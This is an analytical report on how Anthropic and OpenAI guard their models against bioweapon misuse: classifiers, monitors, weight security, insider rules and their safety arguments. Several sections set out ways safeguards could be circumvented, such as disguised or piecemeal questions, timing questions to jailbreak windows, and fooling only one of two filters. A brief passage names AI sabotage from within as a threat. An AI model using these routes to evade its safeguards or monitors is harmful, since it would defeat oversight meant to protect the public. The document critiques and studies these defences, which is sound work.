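OpenAI has agreed not to keep the text its models generate for some API customers. It still screens this text for dangerous biological and chemical information and can act on what it finds. But if OpenAI discovered a jailbreak weeks after an attacker used it, not having a stored copy would presumably make it harder to find out what the attacker had obtained.

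### Where a single failure could matter

The two companies use similar layers of protection but emphasize different ones. Anthropic's published plan focuses mostly on finding jailbreaks and retraining the classifiers to stop them. OpenAI does this too, but puts more emphasis on identifying and banning the people behind the attempts.

| Layer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meant to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
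| Model training | Refusals | Refusals and general answers | Dangerous requests made without a jailbreak |
| Real-time filters | Classifiers on input and output | Topic classifier, then monitor | Jailbreaks that work on the model itself |
| Later checks | Offline monitors | Automated and human review, with bans | Answers that the filters missed, and persistent users |
| Outside information | Hired firms and a bounty | Social media monitoring and a bounty | Jailbreaks that other people have found |

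OpenAI wrote that an attacker would have to bypass the model's refusals and all layers of the filters. Its own description of the filters suggests weaker protection. The monitor examines only conversations that the topic classifier recognizes as biology, so an attacker has to evade only one of the two. OpenAI reduced this risk by making the topic classifier very sensitive, although this sends the monitor many harmless conversations. The filters also check several times during each exchange, so a single miss may not be enough for an attack to succeed.

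Anthropic's input and output classifiers do not depend on each other in this way. If a question gets past the input classifier, the output classifier still checks the answer. But if the classifiers stop working, Anthropic has little other protection, since it already expected jailbreaks to defeat Claude's refusals. In a footnote, Anthropic said that if the output classifiers went down and the system answered harmful questions instead of returning an error, the company would treat this as somewhat like a period when a universal jailbreak was available, only worse. It expected such events to be rare.

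FAR.AI, a research organization that tested ChatGPT agent before launch, was concerned about how much OpenAI's protections relied on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, this monitoring was a "potential single point of failure" if an attacker compromised it. FAR.AI also thought monitoring the reasoning was more robust than checking only the final answer, because the reasoning can show what the model intends to do.

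OpenAI also acknowledged that users might briefly see dangerous information in a summary of the agent's reasoning or in the display of its actions, even if the filters then blocked the final answer. It considered the risk limited because it did not expect these fragments to contain enough usable detail.

OpenAI's layers also share a source of error, because the company used the same three categories to train the model, build the filters and choose accounts for human review. If it put a dangerous kind of help in the low-risk category, all of these layers could let it through, and adding more layers based on the same categories would not help. OpenAI conceded that experts disagree about where some of the boundaries should be, and said it had chosen to be conservative. Anthropic's classifiers depend on the constitution in much the same way, so the company planned to keep consulting experts about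 whether the classifiers covered the right things.

### Protecting the weights

None of these checks would stop someone who stole the weights. Anthropic considered six parts of such a theft: breaking into employees' devices, tampering with software from suppliers, entering offices or coercing staff, attacking cloud systems, turning limited access into wider access, and getting the data out. It said it had added more than 100 security controls and described a few in detail.

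The most unusual protection limits how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the weights. The files are very large, so even an attacker who has broken in would need time to copy them, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft. For example, one terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days to transfer at one megabyte per second. Anthropic published neither its limit nor the size of its model. It called the control preliminary and said it expected "over time" to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, so the protection was not yet complete when Claude Opus 4 came out. The work had already helped Anthropic understand what data was leaving its systems. The company might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

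Another control prevents employees from accessing the weights on their own. An employee has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. The permission then expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one employee's account would still need someone else's approval.

Anthropic also allowed only approved programs to run on company devices and required extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code. It used Claude to help review routine changes. Its October 2024 plans described decoys, including fake model weights, that would reveal an intruder who tried to open them.

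In its policy, Anthropic expected that 5% to 10% of employees would have to work on security. It reported 5.2%, just inside that range, counting "security-adjacent" roles. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic listed "reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as remaining work, which implies that some controls did not yet apply everywhere.

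OpenAI published much less. The system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 contain nearly the same short passage, which lists monitoring, access controls, hardened infrastructure and limits on outgoing data, as well as internal teams that respond to intrusions, study threats and deal with the risk from insiders. The cards also mention extra controls against the theft of a helpful-only version. They do not include staffing figures or specify which attackers OpenAI expected to stop.

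Readers can compare Anthropic's security controls with the attackers it promised to stop, but they can't do the same for OpenAI from its system cards. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description could help a thief, and a short description doesn't prove that security is weak.

### The dispute over insiders

Anthropic narrowed its security promise eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Until then, the ASL-3 standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working secretly for a foreign government. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders".

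A "sophisticated insider" is anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still required protection against "basic" insiders, who have no such access and cannot request it. Anthropic did not publish how many of its employees fell into each group.

On its web page about the policy, Anthropic called this "a minor revision". The day after the release, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused the company of quietly weakening the requirements at the last minute, writing that this "isn't how safety policies are supposed to work". He welcomed the new protections but suspected that the exception might cover a large share of the technical staff, since Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights.

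Greenblatt also doubted that a company could be well protected against organized criminals if it was not protected against its own employees. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, which gives them that employee's access. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, which makes a single stolen account less useful.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The danger behind the CBRN-3 threshold is that large numbers of people could use a model without safeguards, and the company thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal the model, so they did not change the overall risk much. The standard also applied to a threshold for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic argued that the main danger there was the AI itself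 sabotaging the company from within, which does not generally require anyone to steal the weights.

For biological weapons, the argument is plausible but incomplete. An amateur who wants to make a weapon is much more likely to look for a jailbreak than to recruit an Anthropic engineer, but the person who steals the model doesn't have to be the person who makes the weapon. Greenblatt pointed out that someone might steal a valuable model for other reasons and that copies could then spread widely. Anthropic had considered this possibility in its case for the safeguards and judged it unlikely, partly because the thief would have to make the model widely available without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. That is not very reassuring, because noticing the copies would not be enough to get them back.

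Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. Greenblatt suspected that the company's security had met only the new standard, in which case Anthropic might have been breaking its own policy before the change. He also suggested innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, but no public evidence shows whether it had complied with the earlier version.

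The definition of an insider caused another dispute later that year. Anthropic's policy promised protection against "corporate espionage teams", but Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic could not protect Claude's weights from the companies that host them. Amazon and Google already ran Claude in their data centers, and Microsoft was about to join them. A senior executive at one of these companies could order its staff to copy the weights from the company's own machines.

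Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. Another Anthropic employee said the May change had put the threat Habryka described outside the policy. On this reading, people with authorized access at a hosting company also count as insiders. The employee also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve it.

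The policy's wording favors Habryka's narrower reading, because the footnote defining the two kinds of insider is attached to the words "internal employees". The danger may still be small. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think a theft worth attempting within a year, and he did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He objected that the policy seemed to commit Anthropic to more than it was doing. The Anthropic employee was not persuaded but agreed to push for clearer wording or a revision in the next version.

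Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to keep at least the ASL-3 protections on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. These protections include the classifiers and the security controls.

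## The companies' argument that the protections were enough, and its critics

Before release, Anthropic judged the protections around Claude Opus 4 against its own ASL-3 standard, and OpenAI judged those around ChatGPT agent against its promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Both companies published their arguments but left out some details. Both also assumed that a person making a biological weapon would need an AI model's help for weeks or months. This assumption matters because protections that disrupt a long project may do little against someone who needs only one useful conversation.

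### The standard Anthropic set itself

Anthropic's policy required protections robust to persistent attempts at misuse and listed seven criteria for showing this. The public version of the company's safeguards report contains much more evidence for some criteria than others.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | A compelling case that it had mapped the ways to misuse the model catastrophically | A summary, with the details kept internal |
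| Defense in depth | Several layers, each able to catch what the others miss | A description of the layers |
| Red-teaming | Attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently | Results from earlier and near-final classifiers |
| Rapid remediation | It will fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully help an attacker | Expected repair times and a retraining experiment |
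| Monitoring | Evidence, named in advance, that would show the risk is still acceptable | A list of changes to watch for, without numerical limits |
| Trusted users | Other controls make up for the missing safeguards | A short description of how it vets these users |
| Third-party environments | The model also meets the criteria on partners' servers | Nothing, for reasons of confidentiality |

The policy sets no pass mark for red-teaming. A footnote explains that a sensible one would depend partly on how well Anthropic monitors its system and how fast the company responds to jailbreaks.

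Anthropic also had to decide what "robust" meant. It wrote that it could not set a precise numerical target because there are no solid real-world statistics on how likely AI is to help someone make a CBRN weapon. It therefore divided the requirement into two tasks: identifying the most likely ways AI could help individuals make and use these weapons, and putting "significant obstacles" in their way. It counted only the harm AI would add for attackers who otherwise had only the tools available in 2023.

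This reading makes some sense because, when Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could easily find and use universal jailbreaks, and the company says it aimed to change that. But it defended its reading mainly by rejecting two extreme alternatives: that it must guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, or that its safeguards must work 100% of the time. There are reasonable positions in between. For example, the standard could require that a determined attacker usually fails, since an obstacle can be "significant" and still only delay such a person.

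The red-teaming criterion, which Anthropic also had to meet, is closer to that middle position. Safeguards would fail it if an attacker could get past a significant obstacle and then consistently receive dangerous help. The loose reading of "robust" therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic met its standard.

### Anthropic's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People without expertise would need weeks or months to make a biological weapon, and would have to ask an AI model dozens of questions along the way.
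2. Because Claude's protections block these questions, they would need a jailbreak that works on most of them and still produces detailed, correct answers. Anthropic calls this a "highly effective universal jailbreak".
3. Such jailbreaks will rarely be public, because they are hard to find and Anthropic can usually notice and fix them quickly. Those that do appear will probably make the model's answers worse.
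4. Other ways of getting sustained help are unlikely to succeed.
5. The protections therefore put significant obstacles in the way of the likeliest paths to harm, as the standard requires.

Anthropic based the first premise on consultations with experts, including staff at Deloitte and SecureBio, and on a workshop organized by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The company called the premise an expectation and acknowledged some uncertainty about it.

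Anthropic gave several reasons for the third premise. Intensive red-teaming had found very few universal jailbreaks, and all of them seemed to weaken the model's answers. The company also expected the system to become more robust over time, because training a classifier to block one kind of jailbreak can help it block kinds it has never seen. But it conceded that it often could not tell whether a jailbreak had weakened the answers enough to matter, since an answer can lose many details and still contain the one an attacker was missing.

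Anthropic's argument is also limited to attackers who want the kinds of weapon its classifiers cover, and the company said its protection was weaker against other approaches. If its experts overlooked a practical route to a weapon, an attacker who took that route might not need a jailbreak.

### Seven ways to get sustained help

Anthropic then went through seven versions of the threat. It considered the first the most likely and important, and the other six unlikely.

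| How the attacker gets help | Anthropic's reason for limited concern |
|---|---|
| 1. Uses a public universal jailbreak | These will be rare, weakened and quickly fixed |
| 2. Finds a universal jailbreak alone | The attacker would have to find it well before everyone else who is looking |
| 3. Gets a secret jailbreak from someone else, such as a black-market seller | The seller would have to keep it from anyone who might report it, and the purchase could expose the buyer |
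| 4. Exploits a trusted user's exemption | Anthropic vets these users, monitors their use and looks for leaked keys |
| 5. Steals the model weights | Security controls make theft very hard for most attackers |
| 6. Uses a copy that someone else stole and spread | Theft is hard, and Anthropic could notice the copy and act |
| 7. Asks harmless-looking questions that add up to dangerous help | Anthropic designed the classifiers to block this too |

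The second and third cases depend on other people finding the same weakness. Bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks online far outnumber weapon makers, so they will probably find most weaknesses first. But someone who finds an unusual jailbreak and tells nobody could keep using it for a long time. Anthropic's offline monitors might detect its use, or a fix for another jailbreak might happen to block it. Both are plausible, but Anthropic gave no estimate of how long a secret jailbreak would last.

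Its answer to the seventh case is the weakest, because it only describes what the classifiers are supposed to do. Splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking questions is an obvious way to get around a system that looks for dangerous content. A classifier strict enough to stop this reliably would also block many ordinary biology questions.

### One day in five to ten

For its third premise, Anthropic expected that highly effective, public universal jailbreaks would generally be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". At that rate, an attacker working on a 60-day weapons project would have one on 6 to 12 days, or fewer.

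Anthropic did not publish a calculation behind this forecast, but its expected repair times can be used to estimate roughly how often new public jailbreaks would appear. If each stayed open for ten days, the forecast would imply a new one every 50 to 100 days. If each stayed open for only one day, it would imply a new one every 5 to 10 days. The forecast is therefore consistent with about 4 to 73 new public jailbreaks a year, so it does not mean that they will almost never occur.

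Six days of access could also be more useful than it sounds, because someone with 48 questions could save them up and ask eight on each open day. The gaps seriously hinder a project only if the attacker can't plan the questions in advance, for example because each one depends on the result of the last experiment.

The length of the gaps between jailbreaks matters too, because the same forecast can describe a minor delay or a serious barrier. If a jailbreak is available one day in ten and each lasts a single day, the average gap is nine days. This might only slow the project down, since laboratory work often involves waiting anyway. If each jailbreak lasts ten days, the average gap is 90 days, which is longer than the whole project.

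Anthropic said that if jailbreaks turned out to be available far more often, it would very likely notice and could consider more costly measures. It promised to investigate and correct, within 30 days, any change that seriously weakened its argument. That is a reasonable amount of time for a company to review its safeguards, but it is also half the length of a 60-day project.

### If one sitting is enough

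The first premise is meant to rule out a simpler attack, in which someone uses a jailbreak for a day, gets a good plan, and carries it out over the following months without asking the model anything else. Anthropic described this possibility and wrote that it could not confidently judge how likely it was. It "provisionally excluded" such attacks from its main analysis, reasoning that someone with months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from continuing advice than from one short exchange.

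That comparison may be correct, but it doesn't show that a short exchange would be useless. For this attacker, whether a working jailbreak appears at all matters much more than the share of days with one. The table gives the chance that at least one is available during a 60-day project, assuming jailbreaks appear at random.

| Share of days with a jailbreak | Average time each one lasts | Chance of at least one in 60 days |
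|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 day | Over 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 days | About 54% |
| 1 in 5 | 1 day | Over 99% |
| 1 in 5 | 10 days | About 82% |

An attacker who isn't in a hurry could also delay the project until a jailbreak appears. Even in the second row, the average wait would be less than three months. If an attacker can get enough help in one sitting, fixing jailbreaks quickly offers little protection, and the argument depends on how hard jailbreaks are to find and how much they weaken the answers. Anthropic still expected its safeguards to reduce the risk substantially in this case, because the classifiers are designed to block short exchanges as well, but it admitted that it was harder to be sure.

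Anthropic's own planning trial weakens the case for this exclusion, because the company treated the results as a sign of danger even though participants had at most two days with the model.

The best reply is that every plan in that trial contained critical errors. Someone following such a plan without the model would have to find and fix the errors alone, so continued help would be valuable. The Active Site laboratory trial gives Anthropic's premise only limited support, because eight weeks of AI help did not clearly improve the novices' success. A model that makes fewer mistakes would also weaken this reply, since its plans would need less correction later.

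### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI built its case for ChatGPT agent on three claims:

- **Robustness:** with the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes OpenAI had studied.
- **Enforcement:** if a dangerous answer does reach a user, OpenAI will detect this and respond before it leads to severe harm.
- **Access control:** additional security further reduces the risk that someone steals a helpful-only version of the model.

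OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after the launch. It considered this risk small enough because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people who looked for them might lose their accounts, and OpenAI expected to find and fix any that became public.

The word "cannot" in the first claim is too strong. OpenAI would contradict itself if it said both that users are unable to cause severe harm and that a new universal jailbreak might let them get past the safeguards. The argument makes more sense if the second claim applies when the first fails.

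A long project helps OpenAI's enforcement because each conversation is another chance to catch the user. If OpenAI had, say, a 10% chance of catching an attacker in any one conversation, the attacker would have only about a 4% chance of getting through 30. This assumes that each conversation is an independent test. A jailbreak that gets past the monitoring system once may get past it every time, which would make the attacker's chances much better. OpenAI published no estimate of how often its enforcement would catch a successful attacker, and no forecast like Anthropic's of how often jailbreaks would be available.

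Besides disputed dual-use boundaries and dangerous text in the display of the agent's work, OpenAI listed two other risks that would remain:

- Users might collect dangerous information a little at a time, including across separate sessions.
- A planned trusted access program, which would give vetted biodefense and life science customers detailed answers to dual-use questions, could fail to keep out the wrong people.

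Collecting information piece by piece is also Anthropic's seventh case, and OpenAI at least offered some evidence about it, citing a trial in which novices gained no significant benefit from the agent. But each quiz in that trial lasted 60 minutes, so the result is weak evidence of what a patient person could put together over several weeks. For trusted access, OpenAI relied on strict conditions and vetting, which nobody could yet judge because the company was still building the program.

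### What reviewers made of the arguments

AI Lab Watch, the newsletter that had called OpenAI's safeguards "load-bearing", found them moderately robust. It thought OpenAI's shakiest assumption was that users couldn't persistently jailbreak the system. It also doubted that bans would work, since a banned user can open another account. OpenAI had measures against this but published nothing on how well they worked. The newsletter also saw a problem with how OpenAI reported its testing. Outside testers had found weaknesses that OpenAI then fixed, but this didn't show how hard it would be to find another.

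The same review expressed limited concern about the overall danger. It described misuse through a company's servers as easier to solve than some other AI risks, and rated OpenAI's work about as highly as that of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It mainly criticized OpenAI for claiming more than it had shown.

Outsiders, including FAR.AI, soon got Claude Opus 4 to discuss chemical weapons. Some commentators asked how Anthropic could withhold the many steps needed for something worse if it couldn't withhold the recipe for a nerve agent. Part of the answer is that these jailbreaks did not test the new classifiers, which covered only biological weapons. Anthropic had also accepted that single facts would get out. Sympathetic commentators saw the aim as making jailbreaks harder to carry out and easier to detect, which would not stop every skilled attacker.

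Critics also compared the effort of a jailbreak with the effort of making a weapon. If a skilled person needs ten hours to find a jailbreak, that is only about 2% of the working time in a 60-day project of eight-hour days. Someone willing to spend two months in a laboratory would be unlikely to give up because of those ten hours.

This is a strong objection to the phrase "significant obstacles", but the attacker could need more than ten hours. If Anthropic repaired each jailbreak after ten days, the attacker might need six of them, which would take 60 hours, or about an eighth of the project. Searching for jailbreaks also produces many suspicious requests that monitoring can catch. And a novice may not be able to tell whether a jailbroken model has given a correct answer or a convincing mistake.

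These replies are most convincing when the attacker is a lone novice. A group that includes both a skilled jailbreaker and someone with laboratory training would have fewer of these problems. It might also not need a universal jailbreak, because its members could break the model's defenses separately for each of the few questions they could not answer themselves. Anthropic's threshold covers "individuals or groups" with basic technical backgrounds, so such a group is not clearly outside the company's responsibility.

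The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published a much warmer assessment. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, NTI consultant Nikki Teran praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence of danger, publishing a detailed account and inviting outside testers. She recommended the approach as a model for other developers.

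But Teran also wrote that OpenAI had "discovered" that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of interaction with AI. OpenAI had inferred this from its analysis of how an attack might unfold, and warned that the analysis was sensitive to assumptions about attackers' resources and how much AI could help them. Teran left the hardest questions open, including how well the system would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop an attacker. Her praise therefore applies mainly to OpenAI's preparation and gives little independent support to the claim that the protections were sufficient.

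### The companies as their own judges

Outsiders could check only part of either argument. The policy required Anthropic to make a "compelling case" that it had mapped the threats, but the public report omits the details. Readers can't see which weapons the company considered, which steps it thought AI would help with, or why its experts expected these steps to take so long, so they have to accept the most important premise largely on trust. OpenAI likewise published only a summary of an internal safeguards report, leaving out information that might help attackers.

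The companies have a good reason for this secrecy, because a precise account of the most dangerous steps could serve as a guide to them. But a company can still show the details to independent reviewers who agree to keep them confidential. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group found the protections sufficient after seeing the internal report. Outside experts helped with the threat analysis and testing but did not make that decision.

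At Anthropic, the decision was up to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before going ahead. They would probably seek outside feedback on high-stakes decisions, but the policy did not require outside approval. They could also interpret the policy where its wording was unintentionally ambiguous, so they could decide both what "robust" required and whether Anthropic had achieved it.

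If Anthropic had concluded that its protections did not meet the standard, it would have had to restrict the model until they did, for example by blocking some answers or using a weaker model for some topics. If such measures were not enough, it would have had to withdraw the model. This gave the company a strong reason to take its safeguards seriously, but also a reason to prefer an interpretation of the standard that it could meet.

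### The 2026 revision

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy behind this argument with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the world could end up less safe.

Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Its classifiers must be at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. Its recommendation for the industry is more demanding. A developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its model or stealing the weights. Anthropic expects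 to meet this recommendation continuously but says it can't guarantee that, because attackers keep adapting.

| | May 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Company's commitment | Show that protections are robust to persistent misuse | Keep protections at least as strong as the ASL-3 ones |
| Broader safety test | The same standard, binding on Anthropic | A "strong argument", recommended to the industry |
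| If Anthropic can't meet the safety test | Restrict the model | No automatic restriction |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |

The new commitment is easier for outsiders to understand, since it names protections that Anthropic must keep. But it uses the 2025 classifiers as its minimum. A classifier could stay as robust as it was in 2025 and still offer less safety if the model behind it became much more useful to an attacker. The old standard required Anthropic to do whatever it took to show that its protections were robust.

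The recommended test is better than Anthropic's 2025 reading of its own standard in one respect. Its criterion is whether people become significantly more likely to cause harm, so a developer could not pass simply by pointing to an obstacle. But it still rests on the assumption that attackers need continuing help. Anthropic expects a strong argument to show that the protections are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent", which leaves open how much a single successful session would matter.

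GovAI was at first rather negative about the new policy, especially because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. GovAI's reviewers became more positive after studying the policy, partly because Anthropic had not lowered its existing protections. They also preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They thought a pause had always been unlikely, and pointed out that a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones.

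The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which he wrote as thezvi. He objected that the company would judge its own argument: "They decide what is a good argument." He warned that a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself. He also criticized the lack of a fixed test that a model must pass before release. The Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve deployment decisions, but the policy no longer specifies what must happen if the argument fails.

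On biological weapons, however, Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the current risk was low. He cited the need for a jailbreak, Anthropic's monitoring, and the small number of people who want to cause such harm, most of whom he thought lacked the skills. The last reason may be a good reason to think an attack is unlikely, but it would also apply to a model with poor safeguards.

The new policy does require Anthropic to explain itself more often, by publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its deployed models, its protections and the remaining risk. But GovAI pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and decides what to redact, which it described as "grading its own homework". The policy requires outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic currently defines by the model's ability to speed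 up AI research. Heavily redacting the account of biological risks would therefore not be enough to trigger outside review.

According to Anthropic's record of changes, an April 2026 update lets its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, did not change the commitment on known chemical and biological weapons.

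## Measured performance of the filters and trials with novices

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety arguments relied on how often the protections stop a dangerous request and how much a novice can gain despite them. The companies could partly measure both before release. They tested their filters on collections of difficult prompts and ran trials in which people without biology training tried to get dangerous information.

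### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic tested its near-final classifiers on five sets of prompts. It counted a prompt as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the model's answer.

| Test set | Blocked |
|---|---|
| 25 harmful biology questions in about 10,000 disguised versions | 99.7% |
| Attacks from an earlier bounty program that had produced detailed answers | 98.3% |
| Material from Anthropic's own biology planning trial | 100% |
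| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a set of stand-in questions about weapons | 64.6% |

For the first test, Anthropic disguised the 25 questions with known jailbreak techniques. It removed any version so convoluted that even a helpful-only model couldn't answer it. The classifiers missed 0.3% of the rest, or about 30 prompts.

Those 30 misses could be harmless or serious, depending on how they were distributed, which Anthropic did not publish. The 10,000 prompts came from 25 questions, with about 400 versions of each. If Anthropic applied the same 400 jailbreak techniques to every question, one that worked on all 25 would cause only 25 misses. The classifiers could therefore score 99.7% even if the test contained a universal jailbreak.

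An earlier paper from the company, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), did check for this. It used ten questions to test a version that screened for chemical weapons, and found no single disguise that worked on all of them. It also tried 5,681 attacks using techniques left out of the training data. The model blocked 95% of these with classifiers and 14% without them. The 5% miss rate on these unfamiliar attacks is much worse than the 0.3% on known ones, but the two tests covered different subjects and graded answers differently, so the gap only roughly indicates how much harder new attacks are to stop.

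The bounty attacks are a more realistic test because people wrote them to defeat an early version of the classifiers. Anthropic kept only the attacks that had produced at least half as much detail as a helpful-only model would give. Its previous system blocked 93.1% of them and the new one blocked 98.3%, which cut the misses by about three quarters, even though the new classifiers were smaller and designed to block fewer legitimate requests. But the attackers were targeting an older system, and someone attacking the new one would look for its own weaknesses. Anthropic also did not specify whether it had used any of these attacks in training.

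Anthropic took the answers for both tests from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. Claude Opus 4 might word a dangerous answer differently or give it less obviously, so the figures may not apply exactly to that model.

The two low scores in the table are less worrying than they look because WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test omit the most dangerous questions to avoid helping an attacker. Anthropic therefore did not expect its classifiers to block every question, and a score of 100% would suggest that they were also blocking ordinary science. But nobody has published how many of the questions the classifiers should block, so 72.3% could be too low or too high.

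The virology result is still awkward for Anthropic because its classifiers let through more than a quarter of a test that developers use to judge whether a model has worrying knowledge. This is consistent with Anthropic's decision to block only a narrow range of information, but that decision is safe only if the company has correctly identified what an attacker would lack.

### Retraining after an attack

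Anthropic's case also depended on patching jailbreaks quickly. To test this, the company took about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming and split them in half by date. It trained a classifier on machine-written variations of the older half and tested it on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Splitting the prompts by date was a good choice, because developers always have to prepare for later attacks using old ones. But the later attackers were not responding to the retrained classifier. They came from the same red-teaming effort and may have kept using the same ideas, which would make their attacks easier to predict.

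*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on six kinds of jailbreak and three models from other developers. After seeing one example of each kind, the best classifier reduced the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6%. For attacks altered in ways the classifier had not seen, the reduction was 93.6%, which left about 16 times as much of the original success rate. Generating more variations of the example attacks helped a lot, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

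Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognize a successful jailbreak after the model had answered. Neither experiment measured how long a developer takes to recognize one, or whether it would do so if the attacker kept the jailbreak secret. The experiments show that Anthropic can repair a known weakness, which supports only part of its forecast of how rarely jailbreaks would be available.

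The repair also made the classifiers wrongly block more questions from a graduate-level biology set, 21.5% instead of 17.9%. Anthropic thought it could probably avoid this by adding more harmless biology to the training data. If it could not, repeated repairs might gradually make the model less useful to biologists.

### OpenAI's models and filters

OpenAI tested its safeguard layers separately. It first measured how often the trained models gave a safe answer without the filters, using two sets of prompts. Red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety wrote the first set to get forbidden information. The second set resembled risky requests from ordinary users.

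| Model | Safe answers to experts' prompts | Safe answers to prompts resembling real use |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.9% | 90.5% |
| o3 | 82.9% | 89.9% |
| ChatGPT agent | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 92.1% | 95.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 93.6% | 96.8% |

The models with the High label did better than o3 and o4-mini on both sets. gpt-5-thinking gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the experts' prompts, compared with 12.1% for ChatGPT agent, but did slightly worse on the other set. The improvement on the experts' prompts may be partly due to the test, because OpenAI says it collected them in a campaign against ChatGPT agent and reused them three weeks later for GPT-5. Experts attacking GPT-5 directly might have found prompts that worked better on it.

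OpenAI reported each filter's recall (the share of relevant cases it catches) and precision (the share of flagged cases that are relevant). The topic classifier caught 96.0% of biology content, with a precision of 73.7%. The monitor caught 83.8% of dangerous content, with a precision of 64.7%. OpenAI accepted more false positives to catch more dangerous material.

The two recall figures come from very different tests. OpenAI tested the topic classifier on material resembling ordinary traffic and set its sensitivity to catch at least 95% of biology content. It tested the monitor on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks an earlier version had missed and borderline questions biologists had labeled by hand. The monitor's lower score therefore doesn't show that it is the weaker filter, since it might do much better on ordinary dangerous requests and the topic classifier might do much worse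 on biology disguised as something else.

### What the layers might stop together

OpenAI did not publish the share of attacks that would get past the whole system. Its figures for the separate layers allow a rough estimate if the layers fail independently.

ChatGPT agent gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the experts' prompts. The filters block such an answer only if the topic classifier flags it as biology and the monitor then flags it as dangerous. The chance that both succeed is 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80.4%, so the filters would miss the other 19.6%. Unsafe answers would therefore get through on about 2.4% of the experts' prompts (12.1% × 19.6%). For gpt-5-thinking, the figure is about 1.5% (7.9% × 19.6%).

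These estimates are much higher than OpenAI's description of the layers suggests. If an attacker had to get past the model and both filters separately, the figure for ChatGPT agent would be 12.1% × 4.0% × 16.2%, or about 0.08%. The estimate is 30 times higher because an attacker needs to fool only one of the two filters.

Engineers use the same kind of multiplication for physical safety systems. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, warns that the multiplication works only if one barrier's failure does not make another's more likely. Adding barriers does not guarantee this independence, because they may share a cause of failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same concern to AI safety using the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each protection is a slice with holes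 and a second slice helps only where it covers holes in the first.

OpenAI's layers could fail together for several reasons. A question that hides its purpose well enough to get past the model may also get past the monitor, which is also a language model. Both use OpenAI's categories of dangerous biology, so a mistake in those categories would affect both. The published averages don't show how often the filters miss the same answers that the model should have refused, so anywhere from none to all of that 12.1% could get through. The 2.4% figure is therefore an illustration and not a measurement.

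The estimate is also uncertain because the test sets differed. It could be too high, because the monitor was tested on unusually hard cases and the filters check each exchange several times, or too low, because the topic classifier was not tested against people trying to fool it.

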